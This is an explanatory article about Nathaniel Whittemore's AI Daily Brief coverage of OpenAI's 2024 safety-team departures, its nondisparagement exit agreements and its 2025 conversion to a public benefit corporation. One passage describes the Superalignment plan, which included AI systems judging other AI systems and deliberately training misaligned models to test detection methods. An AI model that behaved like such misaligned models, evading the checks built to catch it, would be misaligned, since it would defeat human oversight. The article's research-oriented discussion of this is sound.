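# Nathaniel Whittemore on OpenAI's safety departures and corporate restructuring

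## Whittemore, his podcast and OpenAI before May 2024

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by NLW on air, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a daily podcast and video show on AI news. He also runs Superintelligent, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. His show has covered two connected stories about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One is the departure of leading safety staff in 2024 and the dispute over the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The other is OpenAI's move from nonprofit control toward a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI completed that move in October 2025. Both stories concern whether OpenAI's arrangements for putting its mission ahead of money would hold once a great deal of money was involved.

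### The host and his businesses

Whittemore came to AI from crypto. According to AI Engineer's *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, a biography on a conference site, he earned a history degree at Northwestern University, then worked at Change.org, where he was founding editor of a publication on social entrepreneurship, and at the education investor Learn Capital. He then hosted The Breakdown, a daily show on cryptocurrency and macroeconomics that the news site CoinDesk distributed. In 2023 he made The Breakdown an independent network and began to shift toward AI. He has published the AI show since 4 April 2023, at first as The AI Breakdown.

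CoinDesk's *Nathaniel Whittemore*, a speaker page for its 2024 conference, lists him as chief executive of Superintelligent and host of his crypto and AI podcasts. On 8 May 2024, less than a week before the first OpenAI resignations, Axios' *Crypto media company Blockworks acquires The Breakdown* (2024) reported that he had sold the crypto network to Blockworks, a media company for crypto professionals. Blockworks' announcement listed the podcast, its YouTube channel, its newsletter and a second show about Bitcoin, but not the AI show. Whittemore went on hosting The Breakdown for the new owner, and at the end of July 2024 Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024) still described him as producing two daily podcasts. He has since stepped down from the crypto podcast, as he told listeners in *NLW's Last Breakdown*.

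In McKinsey's interview series *The Committed Innovator*, Whittemore explains that Superintelligent started in October 2023 as an education platform, on the theory that employees did not know how to use the new AI tools. Later it let teams share what they were using AI for. Its main offer then became the "agent readiness audit", in which AI voice agents interview people across a client's workforce, software analyses the answers, and the client gets recommendations on where to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

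So he earns money when companies take up AI. He told McKinsey that the podcast and Superintelligent are separate companies, but that the podcast "is the funnel for Superintelligent" and helps to build its credibility. The show also sells advertising. In April 2026 the listing for *The AI Daily Brief* carried ads for the consultancy KPMG, several software firms and Superintelligent's audit, and offered an ad-free feed at £2.99 a month. OpenAI was not among the sponsors. Because he benefits from AI adoption generally, he has some reason to hope that a quarrel over safety will not put executives off. That is a reason to treat his judgements about how much such a quarrel matters with care, though it hardly proves them wrong.

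### How an episode works

The show comes out six days a week and usually runs 20 to 30 minutes. Whittemore told McKinsey that he has "never had the journalist tag", and he describes the show as interpreting and curating the news and working out what he thinks is important. He draws mostly on other people's work. The publication Every lists his tools as bookmarks on X, Google News, the news aggregator Feedly and the AI search tool Perplexity. Companies pitch him stories, but he doubts that any have made it onto the show.

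A standard episode has several short headlines followed by one main story. Whittemore sets out the reporting on that story, brings in what people have posted about it, and finishes with his own reading. In a typical episode, "AI's Great Divergence" from April 2026, the headlines included a shoe company's turn to AI computing and a change in how OpenAI charges for advertisements. The main story covered two new studies, one from Stanford and one from the accounting firm PwC, on the gap between AI's winners and everyone else. Whittemore then gave his view of what was driving the gap and why some gaps matter more than others. On some days he drops the main story and extends the headlines, as he did in May 2024 when Elon Musk's company xAI raised $6 billion.

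On weekends, Whittemore often reads aloud from somebody else's essay and discusses it. On Sunday 12 April 2026 the essay was by Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia. They argued that AI can replace layers of managers in passing information around a company. Whittemore read through their case and then compared it with the messier way AI agents had spread at Every. Because he read the essay in his own voice, a listener who tuned in halfway could not have told from the sound whose argument it was.

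The main risk in using the show as evidence is therefore attributing a claim to the wrong person. Two neighbouring entries from June 2025, in Metacast's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*, show how to avoid this. The description of "Why Your Company Needs to Move Faster on AI" begins with "NLW argues that" and then gives Whittemore's view. The description of "Sam Altman on The Singularity" also uses the word "argues", but there Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is arguing that the leaps from 2020 to the present are less plausible than those still to come before 2030. The description then links to Altman's essay. It would be a mistake to credit Whittemore with that claim just because he reads it out.

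An episode much closer to the safety dispute, "The Big Shift in AI Safety Discourse", appears in a May 2024 listing of The Breakdown Network's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*. The one-line description is of a reading and discussion "inspired by" a Bloomberg opinion column, and it includes a link whose address contains the words "AI safety is dead". Whittemore evidently thought the column worth an episode, but the description does not show whether he agreed with it.

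The surviving record of the show consists of audio and video, a short description of each episode, and transcripts of some. The descriptions are good evidence of an episode's date, subject and sources, and of the angle he or his team chose for presenting the story, but they are poor evidence of his opinions. One or two sentences of promotional copy cannot show how firmly he made a point in the following 25 minutes, what he conceded, or whether he spent the second half criticizing the essay he had read in the first. Even when a description uses the phrase "NLW argues", it gives a compressed version of the argument. Establishing what he actually thought requires a transcript or his own writing.

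### OpenAI's structure and its safety promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, with the mission of building AI for humanity, as Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) recounts. Donations could not pay for the computing power that large AI models need, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a commercial arm that could take investors' money, an unusual "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

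A cap that high does little to restrain anyone until the company is enormously profitable, and until then its investors want much the same things as investors in any other company. The nonprofit's control was a more immediate safeguard. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's episode notes on Podbean, the nonprofit "made sure to retain ownership and control" of the new company. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, while investors accepted in writing that the mission came before their returns. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board in the autumn of 2023.

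In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The existing method relied on people rating a model's answers, and OpenAI worried that people could not reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they were. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it. This meant using AI systems to help judge other AI systems, searching models automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately training some misaligned models to check that the tests would catch them.

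All this would need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI said that over the four years it would give the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it might buy later. If the company's total supply had grown fourfold, the same commitment would have been 5% of it. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was keeping its word. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year effort.

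### The board crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's control faced its first serious test that autumn. By then, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board had shrunk to six people. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent members Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with each charitable dollar. The board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but in Platformer's view it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side. The three independents needed only one insider to form a majority against Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

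*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on the evening of Thursday 16 November Sutskever scheduled a call with Altman for the next day, when Altman learned that he was out. The board told Microsoft shortly afterwards but no other investor. OpenAI's own managers found out from the public announcement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Brockman and dozens of his colleagues, including three senior researchers, quit the same day. On Sunday, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. More than 90% of employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had helped make the decision to remove Altman.

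Altman was back in the job by Tuesday night. The notes to The New York Times' *(Yet Another) Emergency Pod* record that the deal also overhauled the board, bringing in Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. The nonprofit's formal powers were the same as a week before, but the directors had used the strongest of them and had to reverse themselves within days, because if the staff had left to join OpenAI's largest investor, the board would have had very little left to control.

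On Monday 20 November, when Shear was in charge and Altman's return was not yet agreed, Whittemore was the guest on a live question-and-answer session about the crisis. The session became *What Happened at OpenAI & Why It Matters*, an episode of Hidden Forces, Demetri Kofinas's podcast on finance and society. The two discussed why people were calling the firing a "coup", what Microsoft stood to gain, and to what extent the fight was between people worried about AI safety and "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. The episode notes list these subjects but don't give Whittemore's position on any of them.

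Nobody outside the company could have answered the question about safety with much confidence that Monday. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" and had denied any link to the company's safety practices, and the board had offered no fuller explanation. Two years later, in *OpenAI*, a blog post on Sutskever's testimony about the affair, Zvi (2025) passed on a report by the technology news site The Information that Sutskever had written a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. The memo suggests that the dispute was at least as much about trust as about the speed of AI development, and that the early picture of two ideological camps was too simple. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI until May 2024.

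## The 2024 safety departures and the exit agreements

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The next evening Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI gave his job to its research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Within hours Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, posted that he had resigned too, and gave no reason. By the following morning Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, had added both men to a list of earlier departures that included Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had quit in April.

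Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times struggled to get computing power. His complaint that safety had taken second place to product launches made the headlines, including Goldman and Kahn's (2024) *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models.

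That Friday, CNBC and other news organizations reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team and was moving its members to other groups. The same day, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reproduces Altman's first reply to Leike, in which he agreed that much remained to be done and promised that OpenAI would do it. On Saturday Altman apologized for the equity terms, and Brockman posted a longer statement on safety in both their names. They wrote that OpenAI had helped the world prepare for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work), that nobody had a proven playbook for what came next, and that they would delay releases if safety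 required it. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power.

The table sets these events beside the main episodes of The AI Daily Brief.

| Date (May 2024) | OpenAI | The AI Daily Brief |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Sutskever announces his exit; Leike follows within hours | Two episodes on OpenAI's new model |
| 15 | | "Who Won the Week: Google or OpenAI?" |
| 17 | Leike's thread; news that the Superalignment team is gone; first Vox report | "Senators Debut a New US AI Roadmap" |
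| 18 | Altman apologizes for the equity terms; Altman and Brockman's statement | "The Significance of Ilya Sutskever Leaving OpenAI" |
| 22 | Vox publishes details from the exit documents | "Scarlett Johansson vs. OpenAI" |
| 23 | OpenAI begins releasing former staff from their promises | |
| 24 | | "The Big Shift in AI Safety Discourse" |
| 28 | New safety committee; Toner's interview; Leike joins Anthropic | "What Actually Matters with the Latest OpenAI Controversy" (out by the 29th) |

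Whittemore took four days to give Sutskever's exit its own episode, though he may well have mentioned it in the headlines before then. The dated list of his episodes shows that in the meantime he compared Google's and OpenAI's product launches and went through a Senate plan for AI. Leike's thread and the first Vox report were already public when the Sutskever episode came out, but Whittemore may have recorded it too early to use either. The list gives the day of publication but not the hour of recording, and the episode's description mentions neither Leike nor the exit terms.

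### Deeper concern or routine departure

According to the description of *The Significance of Ilya Sutskever Leaving OpenAI*, Sutskever may have left because of a "deeper concern", or it may have been "a more routine departure than it seems". The description also lists a timeline, the implications for OpenAI and the AI community's reaction as topics. Whittemore gives his own answer in the audio, not the description. The question is a fair one, and there is now a good deal of evidence to test it with.

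Taken alone, Sutskever's exit looked fairly ordinary. He had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, changed sides within days and lost his board seat. Those events could explain his departure six months later, even without a new dispute over safety. In his farewell, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and Marketing AI Institute noted that he had nothing but praise for Altman and Brockman.

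That message is weaker evidence than it looks, because people leaving a job have every reason to be gracious and OpenAI's standard exit terms at the time forbade criticism. It is not publicly known whether Sutskever had signed them, but they cast some doubt on praise from anyone leaving OpenAI that spring. His next move is more informative. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and keep the work clear of short-term commercial pressure. A researcher content with how OpenAI balanced safety and sales would have had little need to start such a company, although he might have done so anyway if he had fallen out with his chief executive.

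The case for a deeper concern rests mostly on Leike, who gave specific reasons that other people partly confirmed. On 21 May Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come near giving it the promised 20%. This does not quite prove a broken promise, since the commitment ran over four years and OpenAI could in theory have made up the shortfall later, but dissolving the team ended that possibility.

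Leike also stayed in the field. Fortune (2024) reported that he had joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic to continue the same mission. His new team would work on scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems that outperform them at a task), on getting strong models to learn well from weaker supervisors, and on automating alignment research. This agenda was close to the Superalignment plan, so he evidently thought the research was still worth doing but that OpenAI was the wrong place for it.

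OpenAI had fired another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April for allegedly leaking information. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* goes through Aschenbrenner's account. He says the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI has denied that the memo led to his dismissal. Because only the two parties' accounts are available, the case is weak evidence for either side.

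OpenAI defended the dissolution by saying it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research as a whole. There is a real argument for this, since researchers who sit apart from the people training the models find out about design decisions late and have to persuade others to act on their findings. If the same people build a model and work on its safety, they can fix problems as they come up. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can complain when the budget doesn't arrive. Once safety becomes part of everyone's job, each group has to weigh it against its own deadlines, and no one in particular is responsible for noticing when a group puts its deadlines first.

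Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* is sceptical for a different reason. It describes a familiar pattern in the technology industry, in which employees raise an alarm and the company "reorganiz[es] the team out of existence" while declaring its work to be everyone's responsibility. It compares OpenAI to Meta, where the process produced the whistleblower Frances Haugen, and to Google, which fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The comparison is suggestive, but a company can reorganize a team after a complaint without doing so as punishment, and OpenAI had just lost both of the team's leaders.

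John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work, and his own departure is mixed evidence on whether the departures were "routine." He left for Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He added that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to it. Still, the company had lost three leaders of this work within three months, and one of them had publicly blamed its priorities. It is hard to call the departures routine as a group, though Sutskever's may have been.

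### What leavers had to sign

The exit agreements affected what former employees could say. Piper's Vox reports of 17 and 22 May, and the documents she obtained, show how the agreements worked.

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit participation units, which entitled the holder to a share of the company's future profits. The units vested over time, becoming the employee's property. Departing employees received exit papers that included a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against OpenAI, and a nondisparagement agreement, in which they promised indefinitely not to criticize the company. A secrecy clause covered the nondisparagement agreement itself, so people who signed could not say that it was the reason for their silence.

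A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, however, the papers expired after seven days, and former employees who asked for more time to consult a lawyer met resistance. OpenAI offered them nothing new in return for their signatures and silence, only the right to keep what they had already earned.

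OpenAI's control over who could sell their units also put pressure on departing employees. The units did not trade on any public market, so holders could cash them in only through sales that the company arranged, in which outside investors bought from staff. The company's documents allowed it to decide who took part, and departing employees who refused to sign were told that they would be excluded. Even if OpenAI never cancelled a single unit, it could leave a former employee with units that were valuable on paper but impossible to sell.

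Kokotajlo is the best-known person to have refused. He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, and he wanted to remain free to criticize it. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued it at roughly $1.7 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets.

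His case shows how strong the pressure was and why outsiders had heard so little. An employee with a mortgage and a week to decide would probably have signed, and after that could not have told anyone why they were silent. Other departing employees may have had nothing critical to say, and outsiders could not tell the two groups apart.

In his apology on 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Four days later, Vox reported that Altman's signature was on documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to take back equity or block its sale. The signature doesn't prove that he read or remembered every clause, but it makes his claim not to have known much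 harder to defend. Several other senior managers had also signed papers that spelled out the threat.

OpenAI quickly backed down. From 23 May it wrote to former employees, saying it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the nondisparagement terms except in agreements where the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. It also removed the clause from its standard papers. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, therefore no longer stood to lose the money he had been prepared to forfeit. In June, after further reporting by CNBC, OpenAI said that former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current ones.

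The show's listings do not indicate what Whittemore thought of any of this. His descriptions of the Sutskever episode on 18 May and the episodes from 22 to 29 May do not mention the agreements. On the day Vox published its second report, his main story was Scarlett Johansson's complaint that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. He could easily have discussed the exit terms in a headlines segment or during another episode, but he did not advertise an episode about them that month, even though they had the clearest documentary evidence of all the May stories.

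He came closest in early June, with a 16-minute episode about an open letter, titled "Do AI Lab Employees Have a 'Right to Warn' The Public About AGI Risk?" According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), thirteen people published the letter on 4 June about weak oversight of the AI industry and poor protection for those who speak up. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two were from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing nondisparagement agreements over risk-related concerns and to set up an anonymous way to raise them with boards and regulators. According to its description, the episode covers the signatories' motives and the public's reaction, but Whittemore again leaves his verdict for the audio.

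### The safety debate in late May

Whittemore's *The Big Shift in AI Safety Discourse*, on 24 May, began with a Bloomberg column that the economist Tyler Cowen had published three days earlier. Cowen argued that the AI safety movement, which had been prominent in 2023 with its calls to pause development, had lost politically. His main evidence was a Senate plan from Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues that heavily emphasized public investment in AI. Whittemore had covered the plan the week before. Cowen thought the practical work of making AI systems safe would continue as part of building them.

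Those are Cowen's claims. Whittemore's title refers to a "big shift", which is milder than a death, and one can agree that the discussion had changed without agreeing that the movement was finished or deserved to be. Cowen's critics could also apply his column to OpenAI. If safety was going to depend on companies' everyday engineering, it mattered a great deal whether people inside them could get computing power for safety research and speak freely if they didn't get it. Leike's thread and the exit papers gave reason to doubt both.

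The next OpenAI episode, *What Actually Matters with the Latest OpenAI Controversy*, followed Helen Toner's interview on The TED AI Show on Tuesday, 28 May. Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, gave her fullest public account of the decision. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She also said two executives had described to the board a toxic atmosphere around him. She concluded that the directors could no longer believe what he told them.

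Bret Taylor, who now chaired the board, answered that an outside law firm had reviewed the affair and found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. That finding can be reconciled with Toner's central charge, which was that Altman had misled the directors, including about safety processes. If the board fired him because it could not trust his reports, its motive was distrust, even if some of those reports were about safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's findings, so outsiders could not check how the firm had dealt with Toner's examples.

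The same day, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. According to the company's notice, which the online bibliography *'AI safety' tag* lists, the committee would make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all OpenAI projects, with the first due in 90 days. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. This was an odd answer to the events of the previous two weeks, because Leike had complained about how Altman and his colleagues set priorities, and Altman would now help review whether those priorities were safe. In September 2024, Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and it gained the power to delay a model's release until its safety concerns were resolved.

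Whittemore had 14 minutes to cover all this. The description mentions the new committee, changes in OpenAI's leadership, and Toner's comments, which it describes as "fueling the fire". The title implies that he meant to separate the important parts of the controversy from the noise, but the description does not specify which parts he considered important. The phrase "fueling the fire" refers to the effect of Toner's remarks on the headlines and does not indicate whether the remarks were true.

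Whittemore returned to the subject of the board within days in "Dueling Letters from the OpenAI Board". Toner and Tasha McCauley had argued in The Economist that OpenAI's experience showed AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, because profit pressure would wear down any internal safeguard. They said governments had to step in. Taylor and Lawrence Summers replied in the same magazine, defending Altman and the company's safety record. In the episode description, Whittemore simply asks listeners which letter they find more compelling.

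### The executive exits of August and September

When senior people began leaving again in August, the show presented the departures mainly as a matter of corporate stability. The description of *OpenAI Has More High Profile Executive Departures* names Brockman, Schulman and Peter Deng, a product executive. It mentions their "exits" alongside Elon Musk's lawsuit and Microsoft's recent listing of OpenAI as a competitor, then turns to what these events mean for OpenAI's "strategic path". The description does not mention safety, even though Schulman had been running the alignment work since May.

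The description is also wrong about Brockman, who had taken what the podcast Everyday AI called an "extended leave of absence" and returned to work in November. Grouping his leave with two resignations makes the August news look more like an exodus than it was.

On 25 September Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned, and research chief Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph followed within hours. Whittemore's description of *What's Really Going on at OpenAI?* again offers two possible explanations, "a silent protest" or "leadership fatigue". It also gets two of the three names wrong, with "McCann" for McGrew and "Zopf" for Zoph, as a comparison with Daily Tech News Show's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup* confirms. Nobody seems to have checked the text closely, which is another reason not to rely much on its wording.

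Fatigue is a plausible explanation for McGrew's resignation, since he said he needed a break. There is less evidence that the three resigned in protest. They resigned on the same day as reports that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, which invited suspicion. But none of them criticized the plan, and Altman said they had decided independently and that he had chosen to announce the changes together. OpenAI had dropped its nondisparagement clause by then, so their silence is somewhat better evidence against protest than Sutskever's was in May.

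Murati's departure fits neither option. She said she wanted time for her own exploration, and in February 2025 she launched an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, with Zoph as a co-founder. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026, which would be hard to explain if he had left in protest. Ambition was at least as plausible a motive as conscience or exhaustion for senior AI researchers in 2024, whom investors were ready to back with enormous sums, but the description left it out.

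## OpenAI's move to a public benefit corporation

On 27 December 2024, three months after Murati resigned, OpenAI confirmed that it planned to turn its commercial arm into a PBC that would run the business, leaving the nonprofit as a shareholder with charitable projects to fund. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, on conditions negotiated with both attorneys general. All three versions turned the commercial arm into a PBC and ended the caps on investors' profits, and they differ mainly in how much power the nonprofit kept.

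| | December 2024 proposal | May 2025 revision | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The PBC's own board | The nonprofit, by means still undefined | The OpenAI Foundation (the renamed nonprofit), which appoints and can remove the PBC's directors |
| Who owns what | Nonprofit gets shares at a value set by outside advisers; investors and staff hold the rest | Nonprofit is a "large shareholder", percentage undecided | Foundation about 26% (roughly $130 billion), Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors the remainder |
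| Limit on investors' returns | None | None | None |
| What the nonprofit is for | Charity in health, education and science | Control of the company, plus charity | Control, a safety committee that can halt releases, and charity |
| Whittemore's title | "OpenAI Reveals Controversial For-Profit Conversion Plans" | "OpenAI Gives Up On For-Profit Conversion" | "OpenAI is Now Officially a For-Profit Company" |

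### The case for capital

OpenAI justified the move by citing a shortage of money, the same problem that had led it to create the commercial arm. In a post about a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI said its founders had begun to worry about funding in 2017. In its December 2024 proposal, it also argued that investors providing money on the scale it now needed wanted ordinary shares rather than a capped return from an unusual legal structure.

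OpenAI needed money. In The AI Daily Brief's *OpenAI's New Deal* (2026), Whittemore discussed Wall Street Journal figures showing that OpenAI expected to spend about $30 billion on training models in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and did not expect to become cash-flow positive until 2030.

But the December proposal asked both to remove the cap on investors' returns and to end nonprofit control, and the need for capital justifies the first request much better than the second. A cap directly limits what an investor can earn, so removing it helps to raise money. Nonprofit control only creates a risk that investors will lose money. OpenAI later withdrew the request to end nonprofit control and kept raising money at higher valuations, so it evidently needed that change less than it had suggested.

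Whittemore's description of *OpenAI Reveals Controversial For-Profit Conversion Plans* correctly identifies the new company as a public benefit corporation. It lists the consequences for OpenAI's mission and its relationship with Microsoft, along with Musk's legal battle and debates about governance. It doesn't mention that the nonprofit would no longer be in charge, which is what made the plan controversial.

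### Musk's bid

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board three years later, and by early 2025 ran a competitor, xAI. He was already suing to stop the conversion when, on 10 February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead, GZERO Media reported. The board formally rejected Musk's bid within days. Whittemore covered the bid in an episode that month.

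Under the December plan, the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares. A charity's directors are not allowed to part with its assets for less than they are worth, so Musk's large cash offer made it harder for them to defend a low price, even if he never expected to win. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, gave this interpretation in *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*, saying most people thought Musk was trying to push the price towards $100 billion so that OpenAI could not convert cheaply.

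OpenAI was then negotiating an investment that would value the whole company at about $300 billion. At that valuation, the nonprofit would have needed nearly a third of the shares to match Musk's offer, and the 26% it eventually received would have been worth only $78 billion. By October, OpenAI's valuation had risen so much that the same stake was worth about $130 billion, and the Foundation was also keeping the control that Musk had wanted to buy.

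Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped the conversion. In March the judge refused to block the conversion before trial, but she offered to hear the central claims sooner than planned.

### What OpenAI gave up in May 2025

The title of Whittemore's 7 May episode, *OpenAI Gives Up On For-Profit Conversion*, is about half right. OpenAI had given up on removing the nonprofit from control, but not on the PBC or on replacing capped returns with ordinary stock. The episode's description partly corrects the title by explaining that the nonprofit would still control the business and that limits on investors' profits would end. But it does not mention the PBC, so anyone who remembered the December description could easily have concluded that OpenAI had dropped the PBC plan.

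Other journalists had the same difficulty. In *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, written for the Associated Press, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) also said that OpenAI was "reversing course" on becoming a for-profit business. Their headline is more exact than Whittemore's because it identifies control as what had changed, as does Oreskovic's (2025), *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*. *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*, from the newsletter Transformer, explained in one paragraph that the PBC was still planned, that the caps would still be removed, and that OpenAI had not defined "control", which presumably meant a majority of the votes.

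Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, thought even that was too generous. In *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, he denied that May had brought a big shift. Until then the nonprofit's directors could themselves stop managers from releasing a dangerous but profitable model. Under the new plan the nonprofit would only help choose the PBC's board, whose directors would have to weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

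Whitmer's other objection concerned enforcement. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court when a charity neglects its purpose. He argued that the plan would replace them with "shareholders who may or may not have any power". Delaware law gives his argument considerable support. To sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose, shareholders generally need to own at least 2% of the company between them, or $2 million worth of shares if it is listed. Someone harmed by the company's product cannot bring such a suit. An investor with a large enough stake can, but investors seldom sue a company for putting their profits ahead of its public purpose.

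Chan Loui was more hopeful. The title of her May interview, 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, phrases Whittemore's claim as a question. She thought it promising that the nonprofit would keep control, provided that OpenAI defined "control" and backed it with specific powers. She disagreed with Whitmer less than this suggests, since both thought the announcement settled very little and wanted the attorneys general to get the important terms in writing.

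They also discussed what the nonprofit would lose once the caps were gone. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps entitled investors to the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value and the nonprofit to everything above it. If OpenAI ended up worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and $260 billion with a 26% stake. At $10 trillion, it would get $9 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion with the stake. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion. Ordinary shares are therefore better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the founders had designed the caps for.

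### The October 2025 deal

In the final version, the Foundation received its 26% stake and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant restores a little of what the Foundation lost when the profit caps were removed.

The attorneys general attached conditions that met several of Whitmer's objections. On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and keeps its power over releases. Its chair, Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, and the Foundation had a year to add another director who was not on that board. The attorneys general are also entitled to advance notice of major changes. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General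 Rob Bonta described an 18-month investigation and said he had obtained concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in California.

In another 80,000 Hours interview, *The nonprofit refuses to die*, Whitmer said he thought the conditions did a fair amount to protect the mission but still left the public worse off than the original structure would have. He doubted that a committee of four part-time members could supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The rule about putting the mission first covers only safety and security, so directors weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on advertising, prices, acquisitions and most week-to-week decisions.

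Whittemore titled his 30 October episode "OpenAI is Now Officially a For-Profit Company". A PBC is a for-profit company, but OpenAI's commercial arm had been one since 2019 and a nonprofit still chose the board, so "now" and "officially" overstate the change. OpenAI pursued one conversion throughout and made a large concession in the middle, but his three titles, read in order, suggest that it announced a conversion, abandoned it and then carried it out anyway. They omit the concession, which was the main thing that public pressure had achieved.

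### Control after the first year

The Foundation's formal power is hard to remove. In a Fortune commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Catherine Bracy (2026) writes that the Foundation holds a special Class N share that lets it control the company's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into the arrangement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The share seems well designed to protect against outside investors, since they cannot take over the board simply by buying more stock.

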